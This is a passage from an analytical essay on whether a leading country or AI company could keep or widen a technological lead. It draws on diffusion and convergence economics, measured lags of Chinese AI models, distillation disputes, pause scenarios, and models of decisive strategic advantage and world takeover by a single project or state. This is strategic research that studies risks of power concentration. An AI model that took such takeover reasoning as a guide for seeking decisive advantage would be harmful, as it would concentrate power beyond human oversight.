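In both versions, the help a rival gets from copying keeps increasing the further it falls behind, which is implausible for a country with few engineers and unreliable electricity. In *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, Benhabib and Spiegel (2005) compared Nelson and Phelps's formula with one in which the contribution of diffusion levels off at a maximum. If the leader grows at 5% and the rival at 2% on its own, the lead settles at 1.43 when the maximum is ten percentage points and at 4 when it is four points. If the maximum is below three points, the lead keeps growing forever. They found that the second formula fitted the data from 1960 to 1995 better. They identified 27 countries whose education in 1960 was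 too low for them to catch up, and 22 of those had slower productivity growth than the United States over the next 35 years.

### The record between countries

Economists roughly estimate that similar economies close about 2% of the income gap between them each year. Barro and Sala-i-Martin found this rate among the American states in *Convergence* (1992), using incomes from as far back as 1840. At that rate, half of the gap, measured in logarithms, disappears in 35 years, so a tenfold lead shrinks to about 3.2 to 1.

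Across a wide range of countries, they found a similar rate only after allowing for differences in factors such as schooling and government spending. Economists call this conditional convergence. Each country approaches an income level set by its own circumstances, and that level may be far below the leader's. This fits the idea of a settled lead, although copying need not be what helps countries catch up. A country with little machinery gains more from each new machine than a country with plenty, so it can catch up even without ideas from abroad.

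The choice of countries can also easily bias studies of convergence. William Baumol reported in 1986 that 16 industrial countries had converged strongly since 1870. De Long (1988), in *Productivity Growth, Convergence, and Welfare*, pointed out that historians had reconstructed long records mainly for countries that were rich by the late twentieth century. Any of those that were poor in 1870 must have caught up to be in the sample. When De Long added countries that had looked promising in 1870, such as Argentina and Portugal, most of the convergence disappeared.

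Since industrialisation, the poorest countries have fallen behind. *Divergence, Big Time* (Pritchett 1997) estimates that income per person in the richest country was about nine times that of the poorest in 1870 and 45 times in 1990. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri 2018) traces 25 technologies across 139 countries. It finds that over two centuries new inventions reached poor countries with shorter and shorter delays, but the gap between rich and poor countries in how widely people used them grew. A technology counts as having arrived even if a country has only a few telephones in its capital, which add little to national output.

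The pattern then seemed to change. Kremer, Willis and You's *Converging to Convergence* (2022) reported that poor countries as a group fell behind by about 0.5% a year between 1985 and 1995 but caught up by about 0.7% a year between 2005 and 2015, with no allowance for schooling or anything else. Even if that rate had lasted, halving the gap would have taken a century. In a published comment, Acemoglu and Molina objected that convergence had not sped up once they allowed for lasting differences between countries. The World Bank's *The Great Reversal* (2024) later reported that half of the 75 poorest countries were losing ground to the richest economies, for the first time this century.

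This evidence shows that the second premise was false for most poor countries over most of the last two centuries. That should reassure a leader only a little, because the countries that fell behind were never going to threaten it, and the most successful follower still might. South Korea and China both grew several times as fast as the United States for decades, so an average across 139 countries understates how quickly a serious rival can gain on the leader.

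### When a rival goes past

A rival cannot overtake the leader through diffusion alone, because at parity there is nothing left to copy. It must also grow faster than the leader without copying. If the leader grows at 5% a year and the rival would grow at 7% without copying, with δ still at 10%, a lead of 1.35 to 1 disappears in about nine years. The former leader can then copy the new one, and if it does so at the same δ, the new leader's advantage settles at 1.22 to 1.

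However, strength in a conflict depends on size as well as technology. A rival with four times the leader's population and the same share of people at work can produce more in total without matching the leader's output per worker. If the leader's output per worker settles at 1.35 times the rival's, the rival's total output will be about three times the leader's. The spread of technology can therefore leave the leader much weaker overall, even if it keeps a permanent lead in technology.

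A rival may also overtake because the leader has done well. In *Leapfrogging in International Competition*, Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon (1993) assume that producers normally improve through experience, so the leading country stays ahead and pays higher wages. Then a new technology becomes available to everyone. Experienced users of the old technology are at first less productive with the new one, so the leader's firms sensibly ignore it. Firms in the poorer country have less experience to lose and pay lower wages, so they adopt it. As they gain experience, the new technology becomes more productive than the old one, and their country overtakes the leader.

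In the leapfrogging model of Brezis and colleagues, a rival overtakes the leader only if their wages differ greatly, a new technology starts out inferior but has much more room to improve, and old skills are of little use with it. They proposed the model to explain how Britain passed the Netherlands in the eighteenth century and how the United States and Germany later passed Britain. It shows how leadership can change hands, but because it was built to fit a few famous cases, it does not show how often this happens. Even perfect secrecy would not protect a leader from this kind of leapfrogging, because the rival wins with a technology that the leader could have used but did not want.

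### The measured lag in AI

AI provides a more recent test, because several groups now measure how many months one set of models trails another. Some compare Chinese models with American ones, and others compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which developers keep on their own computers. The comparisons overlap because the best open-weight models of 2026 have mostly been Chinese.

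More recent measurements vary around Epoch AI's average lag of seven months for Chinese models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June 2026, performed about as well as an American model released the previous December. In hacking and other cyber tasks, it matched an American model from February. Clark (2026) quotes similar tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in *Import AI 465*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives figures for the autumn.

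| Period | Comparison | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of 2025 | Open-weight models, cyber tasks | 6 to 10 | AISI, in Clark |
| October 2025 | Open-weight models, overall | 3 | Epoch AI |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | 8 | CAISI |
| January to May 2026 | Open-weight models, overall | 4 | Epoch AI |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 | CAISI |
| July 2026 | Open-weight models, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 | AISI, in Clark |
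| September 2026 | Open-weight models, visual and spatial reasoning | 7 | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber tasks | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |

Series that track the lag over time disagree on whether it is growing or shrinking. The lag AISI measured in cyber tasks shortened between 2025 and 2026, while Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the overall lag of open-weight models had widened slightly since October 2025. CAISI's two figures differ by two months, but each depends on a single Chinese release.

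Because models come out at irregular intervals, the size of a lag depends on how it is measured. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that a lag can be measured from the leading model just above the trailing one, from the leading model just below it, or from smooth curves fitted through all the models. In AISI's cyber tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro fell between models from August and November 2025. Counting back from April 2026, when CAISI tested it, its lag was about eight months if measured from the August model and five if measured from the November one.

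The choice of test matters even more. CAISI noted that on the results DeepSeek chose to publish, the company's model matched American models that were only two months old, rather than eight. GLM-5.2's ranking also depended on the test. Z.ai, its developer, placed it between two recent Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, at coding. But on CAISI's private software test it scored 42%, while the older Opus 4.6 had scored 60%.

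Assessments disagreed most about Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. When Moonshot released it in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had passed Opus 4.8 in a ranking of chatbots' text answers, at 40% lower cost. But a government assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found it significantly below the latest leading models at cyber tasks. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that it was about six months behind overall, and at least four months.

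The same blogger observed that "the months are denser now". If progress speeds up, a constant six-month lag means a growing lead in what the models can do. Otherwise, the diffusion model predicts a roughly constant lag once a lead has settled.

### How much of the catching-up is copying

Distillation, a form of copying, has become the subject of a diplomatic dispute. It means training a model on the answers of a more capable one, so that an expensive American answer can be used many times. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University did this in 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model made by the Chinese company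 Alibaba.

*US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic complained in July 2026 that Chinese companies were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation. In September the US government publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models. According to a US official quoted by AsiaOne, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but promised nothing specific.

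The same official said Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have a stake in the answer, since American companies want protection from cheaper competitors and Chinese developers want credit for their own work.

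The steady lag doesn't show how much of the rival's progress comes from diffusion. In the diffusion model, once the lead is stable, the lag equals the share of the rival's growth that comes from diffusion divided by δ, the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month. A lag of seven months could mean that diffusion supplies 80% of the rival's progress and closes 11% of the gap each month, or that it supplies 20% and closes 3%. The two cases look the same until something interrupts diffusion. If all diffusion then stopped and the leader kept its pace, the lag would grow over the following year by almost ten months in the first case and by less than two and a half in the second.

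Copying from American models may already have been partly interrupted. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai missed its November date for a new flagship model, and that one person familiar with the matter partly blamed better safeguards against distillation at American companies. This is only thin evidence that the copying had mattered, because it comes from an anonymous source and concerns one model, and because a new US rule restricting access to overseas computing power took effect the same month and will blur any later comparison. Z.ai also released a smaller model that November, and says a new design makes it as good as models three or four times its size. If so, the company is making substantial progress of its own.

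The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. This fits the diffusion model, in which a rival that only copies stays close behind the leader as long as the leader keeps advancing, but never overtakes it.

### What happens if the leader stops

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) propose that people who want the leading AI companies to slow down for safety ask "What would the US-China gap look like if we slowed down?" rather than measure the current lag. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other channels.

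In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models the same problem using an index of AI capability that runs from 0, where AI can do the work of machine-learning engineers, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The lead is a difference on that index, not a ratio. Each month the rival gains a certain amount from its own research, plus a fixed fraction of the gap, which is the rate of diffusion. If the leader moves at a constant speed, the gap settles at the difference between the leader's speed and the rival's own speed, divided by the rate of diffusion, just as the logarithm of the lead does in the simpler model.

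If the leader halts, the rival gradually runs out of new things to copy. Suppose the leader is 30 points ahead and the rival is advancing by five points a month, one from its own research and four from copying, which puts it six months behind. Once the leader halts, the rival's gains from copying shrink as the gap does. After six months it still has nine points to go and is advancing by little more than two points a month, so it draws level only 12 months after the halt. A rival that made all five points a month by its own research would draw level in six.

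The formula for the time to catch a halted leader is

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ

where u is the rival's gain from copying divided by its gain from its own research at the moment the leader halts. In this example u is 4 and δ is about 13% a month.

In Gan's main scenario, a rival is six months behind the leader, gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion, and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader halted. These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of any country's position. Gan took the two time figures from the AI Futures Project, which writes forecasts and scenarios about AI, and the 81% is the share that makes them consistent in the model. That share is sensitive to both figures. In the simplest version of the model, if catching up still took 12 months, the share would be 94% for a lag of four months and 58% for a lag of eight months.

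A rival six months behind would be far more dangerous if it had as much computing power as the leader. Even with no help from diffusion, it would catch the halted leader in 4.4 months rather than a year. That is less than the six-month lag because, in the model, research speeds up as computing power grows and as AI does more of the work.

A leader that slows down keeps its position more easily than one that stops. It stays ahead as long as it moves at least as fast as the rival's own research, which in the main scenario runs at only 13% of the leader's full speed at the same level of capability. The leader could move that fast by using less than 1% of its computing power to make its models more capable, instead of the usual half. The gap and the time the leader had in reserve would still shrink.

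Overtaking a halted leader might not have much lasting effect either. If the leader waited three years while the rival advanced, the rival would pass it during the wait. The rival would then have nobody to copy and would have to rely on its own slower research. In the main scenario, the leader would restart and still reach the top of the index first, in the fortieth month. The rival's temporary lead would matter only if the rival could use it before then.

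Gan calculates that halving the rate of diffusion would lengthen the rival's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and that slowing the rival's own research by a quarter would lengthen it to 13.5. The calculation leaves out what either change would cost and whether anyone could achieve it.

If both sides stop improving their models but keep installing chips, the gap between the models stays the same while the time needed to close it shrinks. A leader that tracked only the gap would miss this change. A rival that secretly resumed work one year into such a pause would need 8.6 months to catch up, and one that resumed after two years would need 5.7 months.

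## When a lead feeds on itself and grows

In the diffusion model, copying adds most to a rival's growth when the rival is furthest behind. But a larger lead may also raise the leader's growth rate relative to the rival's, and this is the strongest objection to the argument's second premise. The lead would then reinforce itself, and the leader might pull away for good without interfering with anyone.

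### Growth that speeds up with size

Two parties that grow at the same constant rate keep the same ratio for ever. Suppose instead that a party's growth rate is proportional to its size, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. If the growth rate is k times output, then output after t years is

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

where Y0 is the starting output. This is hyperbolic growth, one kind of superexponential growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. With k = 0.01 and starting sizes of 2 and 1, the leader begins by growing at 2% a year and the rival at 1%:

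| Year | Leader's output | Rival's output | Lead | Leader's growth rate | Rival's growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2% | 1% |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 | 4% | 1.3% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 | 10% | 1.7% |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 | 100% | 2% |

The rival's growth speeds up throughout, but the rival still falls further and further behind. The formula gives the leader infinite output in year 50, so it can only describe a period before some limit takes effect.

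The lag, meanwhile, never changes. Both economies follow the same path, with the rival always 50 years behind the leader. The steady seven-month lag of Chinese AI models therefore doesn't rule out a self-reinforcing lead.

The same arithmetic applies to smaller leads. If two countries grow at 3% a year and one's economy is 50% larger, it is about 14 years ahead of the other. If they stay 14 years apart while growth accelerates until output doubles every two years, the leader will be seven doublings ahead, with 128 times the other's output.

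### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Tom Davidson made the fullest version of this case in August 2025, in Forethought's essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world. At present, a country can turn its income into machines much more easily than into workers. If AI and robots could do all human work, a country could invest its output in more labour, which would produce more output to invest. Davidson expects this loop to make growth superexponential, though he acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed growth up much. The leader could then produce more than 99% of the world's output without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

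However, countries that trade extensively grow as one economy, so their growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If growth rates were proportional to size and all the other countries traded among themselves, they would grow three times as fast as the United States on its own. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the others.

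Davidson thinks the United States could come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during its industrialisation, and a similar rise in American output relative to the rest of the world's would take America's share to about 70%. The comparison is generous, because Britain's share only rose from about 1% to about 8%, far short of half. But the United States and its allies together already produce more than half, so a bloc wouldn't need a rise like Britain's.

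No country makes everything it needs to keep growing, either. If the United States cut off trade, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about building the machines that print advanced chips. In Forethought's illustration, an abrupt end to trade cuts every country's output to a third, which leaves the leader's share unchanged, so it can still grow to dominance. That result depends on every country losing the same fraction of its output. If a leader with 60% of world output lost two-thirds of it while the others lost half of theirs, it would end up level with the others combined. Davidson considers a gradual separation more plausible, and points out that a temporary loss may seem minor to a country whose output doubles every year.

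Continuing to trade can also shrink a leader's lead. Suppose the leader produces 60 and the rest of the world 40, and trade adds 10 to each. The leader has grown by 17% and the others by 25%, so the ratio between them has fallen from 1.5 to 1.4. If the gains are equal in amount, a party can outgrow its trading partners only while it is smaller than they are. To widen its lead, a large leader would need more than an equal share of the gains, which it might get if it were the only seller of advanced AI. Davidson thinks that if several American companies competed to sell AI to German manufacturers, the manufacturers might capture most of the gains.

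Members of the winning bloc may also have trouble trusting one another. If a hundred people each controlled 1% of output, 51 of them could band together and outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the winners could do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresaw this might prefer that nobody started. Davidson suggests several ways around the problem and finds two especially convincing. A shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a single country's government could stop its own regions or factions from breaking away.

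### The return of suppression

Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. OpenAI made it much easier for others to build systems like o1 when it announced the model with a graph of how performance improved as the model used more computing power on each answer. Customers can distil the models they pay to use, and engineers can take apart a chip or a robot.

The incentive to sell abroad makes this worse. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI would earn the most by working with them. It might teach German workers to build better robots with German machines, and those robots would then build the next generation in Germany. To stop this, the American government would have to ban many sales that would make Americans richer. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated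 effort to block diffusion. A small group that had seized power might make that effort, and so might an American-led bloc trying to outgrow authoritarian countries.

So even a lead that feeds on itself partly depends on suppression, because keeping the leader's discoveries from spreading to rivals is a form of suppression. It is milder than sabotage or conquest, since it leaves a rival's own growth alone. But a ban on chip sales also slows the rival's own research, and Forethought describes the existing controls on AI chips as the beginning of such an effort.

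Combining hyperbolic growth with the diffusion model shows how much blocking a leader needs. Suppose the leader is 10% larger than its rival and growth rates are proportional to size. If the rival would grow at rate g without diffusion, the leader grows faster by about a tenth of g. Diffusion that closes the gap at rate δ adds about a tenth of δ to the rival's growth rate, so the lead widens only if g is greater than δ. When economies grow at 3% a year and diffusion closes 10% of the gap each year, the lead shrinks. If growth reached 30% and diffusion stayed at 10%, even a small remaining lead would start to widen.

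Whether diffusion would stay at 10% depends on how far apart the two sides' AI systems are when growth takes off. If the rival's human engineers had to work out how a superintelligent machine's inventions worked, copying might go no faster than it does now, and a product could be obsolete before they had finished. But if the rival had AI nearly as good, that AI should speed up copying as well as invention, and copying is usually easier. A leader with a small lead could therefore expect more trouble from copying than a leader with a large one.

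A single company might find secrecy easier than a country, because it can choose its own sales, but it would start out much smaller. Davidson imagines an AI company that acquires $1 trillion of factories and equipment and has nine months before competitors match its AI. The rest of the world owns about $400 trillion, so the company's holdings would have to double every month to overtake it. He originally doubted this would happen because he expected a doubling time of about a year when AGI first arrived. He later decided that the AI available after a burst of automated research was a better basis for the estimate. That makes the scenario more plausible, though he still thinks it unlikely.

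### Hoarding discoveries

A leader might also keep its discoveries secret without any explosion in growth. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, assumed that AI would bring something like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster, with many projects taking part. He argued that even then there was at least a 30% chance that a single project would gain the ability to take over the world.

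In Kokotajlo's model, a project can extend its lead without innovating faster than everyone else combined. Each project can use every published discovery as well as its own secret ones. The project with the most secret discoveries therefore has the most to work with, even if the others together make far more discoveries, and it adds to its secret stock slightly faster than the runner-up does.

Kokotajlo argued that at several points in the last 300 years, a 30-year lead would have let one state conquer the whole world. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and a fighter aircraft could have shot down those from 30 years earlier until it ran out of ammunition. Faster progress would shorten the lead required, as Aschenbrenner also later argued, and Kokotajlo put the shortened lead at between about four months and three years. He expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research,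 noting that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. The military comparison is probably the weaker half of his argument, since destroying an old fleet is much easier than governing the world it protected.

Kokotajlo later found a different flaw. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (short for decisive strategic advantage), he wrote that his original argument was wrong because it had confused a lead in discoveries with a lead in time. If every project kept everything secret, the leader's stock of discoveries would grow faster than the others', but its lead in time would stay the same. He compared the projects to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart and stay three seconds apart as the distance between them grows.

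If most discoveries are public, the lead in time shrinks. Suppose a project has ten secret discoveries that its nearest rival lacks, while the world publishes ten equally useful ones a year. The project is about a year ahead. If AI raises the public total to 100 a year and the project's secret discoveries increase to 12, its lead is larger in discoveries but only about six weeks in time. By Kokotajlo's standard, a decisive lead would be 300 discoveries, or 30 years' worth at the old pace.

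This correction leaves room for a leader that does much of the world's research itself. Kokotajlo still thought that a corporation with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a multi-year takeoff would probably have enough. Paul Christiano, the AI researcher whose picture of gradual progress Kokotajlo was answering, agreed that a major world power might pull ahead and win a war easily, but thought this much less plausible for a company.

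### A model with three gaps

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, tried to find out when such feedback would overcome diffusion. The model follows a leader and a rival through three gaps, each measured as the logarithm of the leader's level divided by the rival's. Technology (x) is how good each side's AI is, deployment (z) is how widely its economy uses AI, and hardware (h) is its capacity to run AI. In slightly simplified notation, the gaps change each year by

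change in x = φ + λx·x + β·z

change in z = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·(z − h)

change in h = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

Here y is the gap in income per person. The term with τ applies only when deployment has outpaced hardware. The technology gap then responds to h instead of z, because a party learns only from the AI it can run. The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, which lasts between three months and two years and then fades.

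| Symbol | What it measures | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| λx | How a technology gap affects its own growth | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| β | How much the leader learns from wider use of AI | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens use | 0 to 1 |
| λz | How fast a deployment gap closes by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| μ | How much extra income becomes extra hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| λh | How fast a hardware gap closes by itself | −0.37 to −0.1 |
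| τ | How tightly scarce hardware limits deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |

If λx is negative, the first equation is the diffusion model again, with λx in place of −δ and an added term for learning from use. If λx is positive, better AI speeds up the leader's research by more than diffusion helps the rival, and the gap grows faster as it widens. Because x is the logarithm of the lead, the lead squares each time x doubles. At λx = 0.1, with no other feedback, this happens about every seven years, so a lead of 2 becomes 4, then 16, then 256. At λx = 0.5, it happens about every 17 months.

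When hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly, the gaps close after the head start only if

λx + λz < 0 and λx·λz > β·ρ

The second condition requires the forces that close each gap to outweigh the loop in which wider use improves the technology and better technology widens use. Sytsma calls this loop a flywheel. Suppose both gaps would close at 20% a year on their own. The left side of the condition is then 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the leader's advantage fades. If they are both 0.3, the product is 0.09 and the gaps grow, even though technology diffuses steadily to the rival.

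Scarce hardware slows the flywheel but creates another loop, in which the leader spends its extra income on hardware, uses more AI, learns from it and earns more. With investment still quick to respond, the gaps grow if

β·μ > λx·(λh + μ)

Suppose β is 0.5 and catch-up closes the technology and hardware gaps at 20% a year each. If μ is 0.05, the left side is 0.025 and the right side is 0.03, so the gaps close. If μ is 0.1, the left side is 0.05 and the right side is 0.02, so the gaps grow. Sytsma's range for μ corresponds to spending between 0.3% and 10% of national income on AI infrastructure, and spending at the upper end would amount to a wartime mobilisation.

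### What the simulations assume

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from these ranges. In about a fifth of the runs the gaps closed. In about half, the leader's income reached a hundred times the rival's within 20 years:

| Head start | Gaps close: quick investment | Gaps close: slow investment | Hundredfold lead: quick investment | Hundredfold lead: slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
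| 3 months | 20% | 24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% | 22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 20% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 20% | 62% | 58% |

A longer head start made extreme leads more common but hardly changed how often the gaps closed. In the remaining runs, the gaps were growing, but the leader's income averaged only about 1.3 times the rival's after 20 years. Some of the head starts were large even without feedback. At the top of the range, a two-year head start gave the leader technology about seven times as good as the rival's.

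These percentages are a poor guide to how likely dominance is, because Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. That made 62.5% of the draws positive, and in this model a positive λx always makes the gaps grow. Most runs therefore assumed the feedback whose effect they were meant to explore. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold lead, 1,942 (96%) had a positive λx. Roughly 2,500 runs should have had a positive λx, so about 78% of those reached a hundredfold lead, compared with about 5% of the others (82 out of roughly 1,500). Someone who gave a positive λx only a one-in-ten chance, and kept everything else the same, would put the overall chance of a hundredfold lead at about 13% instead of 51%.

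The upper limit of 0.50 is also hard to justify. Sytsma started from an estimate that improvements in AI software are equivalent to doubling computing power every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of about 1.4 a year. The calculation assumes that automating research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for the wider economy, and that a quarter of the extra speed remains after diffusion. The result, 0.53, is the leader's yearly growth advantage in technology. But the equation multiplies λ by the existing gap, x, so using 0.53 for λ gives that advantage only when x is 1, a lead of about 2.7 to 1. A constant growth advantage belongs in the equation as φ. Even with that correction, a constant advantage of 0.5 would produce a hundredfold lead in technology in about nine years if it lasted that long.

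Sytsma concedes that catching up might get easier as the gap widens, and that the gap would then settle at a very large but finite size. If λx starts at 0.1 and falls by 0.02 for every unit of x, the technology lead would stop growing at x = 5, or 148 to 1. If λx fell by 0.05 per unit instead, the lead would stop growing at about 7 to 1. Either lead would be enough for a leader that only needed to stay three times as strong as its rival, so a permanent lead doesn't require a gap that grows for ever. However, the boost a rival gets from copying can also level off as the gap widens, as in the formula Benhabib and Spiegel favoured, which would help the leader.

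The model has no trade apart from capital flows, so it leaves out the German factories. It has only two parties, so nobody can form an alliance. It also measures income, not military strength, and a rival with a hundredth of the leader's income might still have enough nuclear weapons to deter the leader.

### If the rival waits too long

A leader that pulls away by itself gives its rivals a reason to hold it back. Sytsma took the runs that ended in a hundredfold lead and let the rival act once the leader's income reached five times the rival's. Under "full-stack denial", the rival slows the leader's research and restricts its hardware. Under "ecosystem containment", the rival limits how widely other countries adopt the leader's AI. The table gives the share of runs in which each policy kept the lead below hundredfold until year 20.

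| Rival's policy | Technology feeds itself (λx positive) | Only the other loops operate |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3% | 30% |
| Denial, medium | 6% | 68% |
| Denial, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Containment, weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| Containment, medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19% |

With self-reinforcing technology, in runs where even strong denial failed to prevent a hundredfold lead, it delayed that lead by only 1.3 years on average. Acting earlier helped, but strong denial at the earliest point tested still worked only about a quarter of the time. In an online summary also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives the median time to a hundredfold lead as about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and about 14.5 years without it. A few of the self-reinforcing runs took only three years.

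Denial probably did poorly in large part because of how Sytsma defined it. The strong version lowers λx by 0.06. Positive values of λx were spread evenly up to 0.50, so this cut turns only 12% of them negative, and strong denial succeeded in 11.5% of these runs. The medium and weak versions would turn 8% and 4% negative, and they succeeded in 6.2% and 3%. The match can't be exact, because runs that reached a hundredfold lead probably had higher values of λx than average. Still, the simulations mostly show that a small reduction in a strong feedback leaves it strong, and they don't show what would happen if a rival could halt the leader's research altogether.

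This makes pulling away peacefully less appealing to a leader. Rivals that believe in the feedback have their best chance of stopping it at the beginning, while the leader is only slightly stronger than they are. A leader that expects them to try may want to restrain them first, even though its own growth would have been enough to pull away.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI companies have begun to publish evidence about the size of λx. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) described a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, AI agents in the company's research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the humans' working time. The number of experiments per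 researcher running them also reached a record in August, although OpenAI's computing power had grown too.

These are measures of activity, and OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than they suggest. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed a human to intervene at least once, and agents did very little high-level planning. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's later finding that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

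Unevenness limits the overall gain because the slow parts come to take up most of the time. If agents did half of all research work instantly and the other half took as long as before, research would go only twice as fast. That limit rises as agents learn to do more of the work. Their success rates generally improved between January and July at several levels of difficulty. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

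But λx is positive only if the leader's better AI speeds up its research by more than diffusion helps its rivals, so faster research at OpenAI is not enough. Rivals have AI agents too, and if agents sped up everyone's research equally while the lag stayed at seven months, the American lead in capability would grow, as it does under hyperbolic growth. If agents also made copying faster, the lag could shrink.

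OpenAI also expects computing power to become a more important bottleneck as others disappear. Much of the leader's advantage would then come from having more chips, and the feedback would depend more on how quickly the leader could turn income into hardware. In Sytsma's simulations, rivals often broke this loop, even after the leader had become five times as rich.

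## What diminishing returns and physical limits do to a lead

A lead can compound only while each of the leader's gains speeds up the next. People who doubt that this can last often appeal to diminishing returns, but they use the phrase for two different claims. One is that each advance takes more research than the last, though there may always be another to make. The other is that performance has a ceiling, which everyone will eventually approach. If advances only become harder, a lead can shrink and part of it can still last forever. A ceiling eventually closes the gap in whatever kind of performance it limits.

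### Research gets harder at the frontier

Many economic models treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the growth each researcher produces. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that research effort had risen substantially across a range of industries, products and firms while research productivity had fallen sharply. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling in the density of computer chips. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

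This slows the leader before its rivals, because the leader has already made the easier discoveries. A simple formula shows how:

growth rate of A = S / A^β

Here A is a party's technology, S is its research effort, and β measures how quickly research gets harder. Suppose β is 3 and the rival's technology is half as good as the leader's. Since 2^3 is 8, each of the rival's researchers produces eight times as much growth as one of the leader's, even if the rival copies nothing.

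The rival does not necessarily catch up, though. If it has only a tenth of the leader's researchers, it grows at 8/10 of the leader's rate and falls further behind. As long as both sides expand their research at the same pace, the leader's tenfold advantage in effort produces a lead in technology that settles at the cube root of ten, or about 2.15 to 1. If the leader's effort grew by 6% a year and the rival's by 3%, the lead in technology would keep widening by about 1% a year.

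The formula also gives the condition for a lead to reinforce itself. With β at 3, the leader's growth speeds up only if doubling its technology raises its research effort more than eightfold. AI that does research might achieve that, but a somewhat better tool for human researchers probably wouldn't.

Evidence from other countries partly fits this picture. Boeing and Hünermund (2020), in *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?*, compared firms' growth with their research spending, adjusted for wages. Research productivity fell by about 5.2% a year in Germany, close to the American rate, and by 23.8% a year among companies listed on China's stock exchanges. But between the early and late 2010s, the Chinese decline was only 7.3% a year. In a later essay for the OECD, they suggest the change may reflect China's move from catching up to working near the research frontier. The formula would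 predict such a change, because a party that grows quickly also uses up its easy discoveries quickly.

But the Chinese figures may reflect copying as much as research. The method counts growth from other people's technology as the work of a firm's own researchers, so a slowdown in copying would look like a fall in research productivity. It also counts sales that a firm has taken from its competitors.

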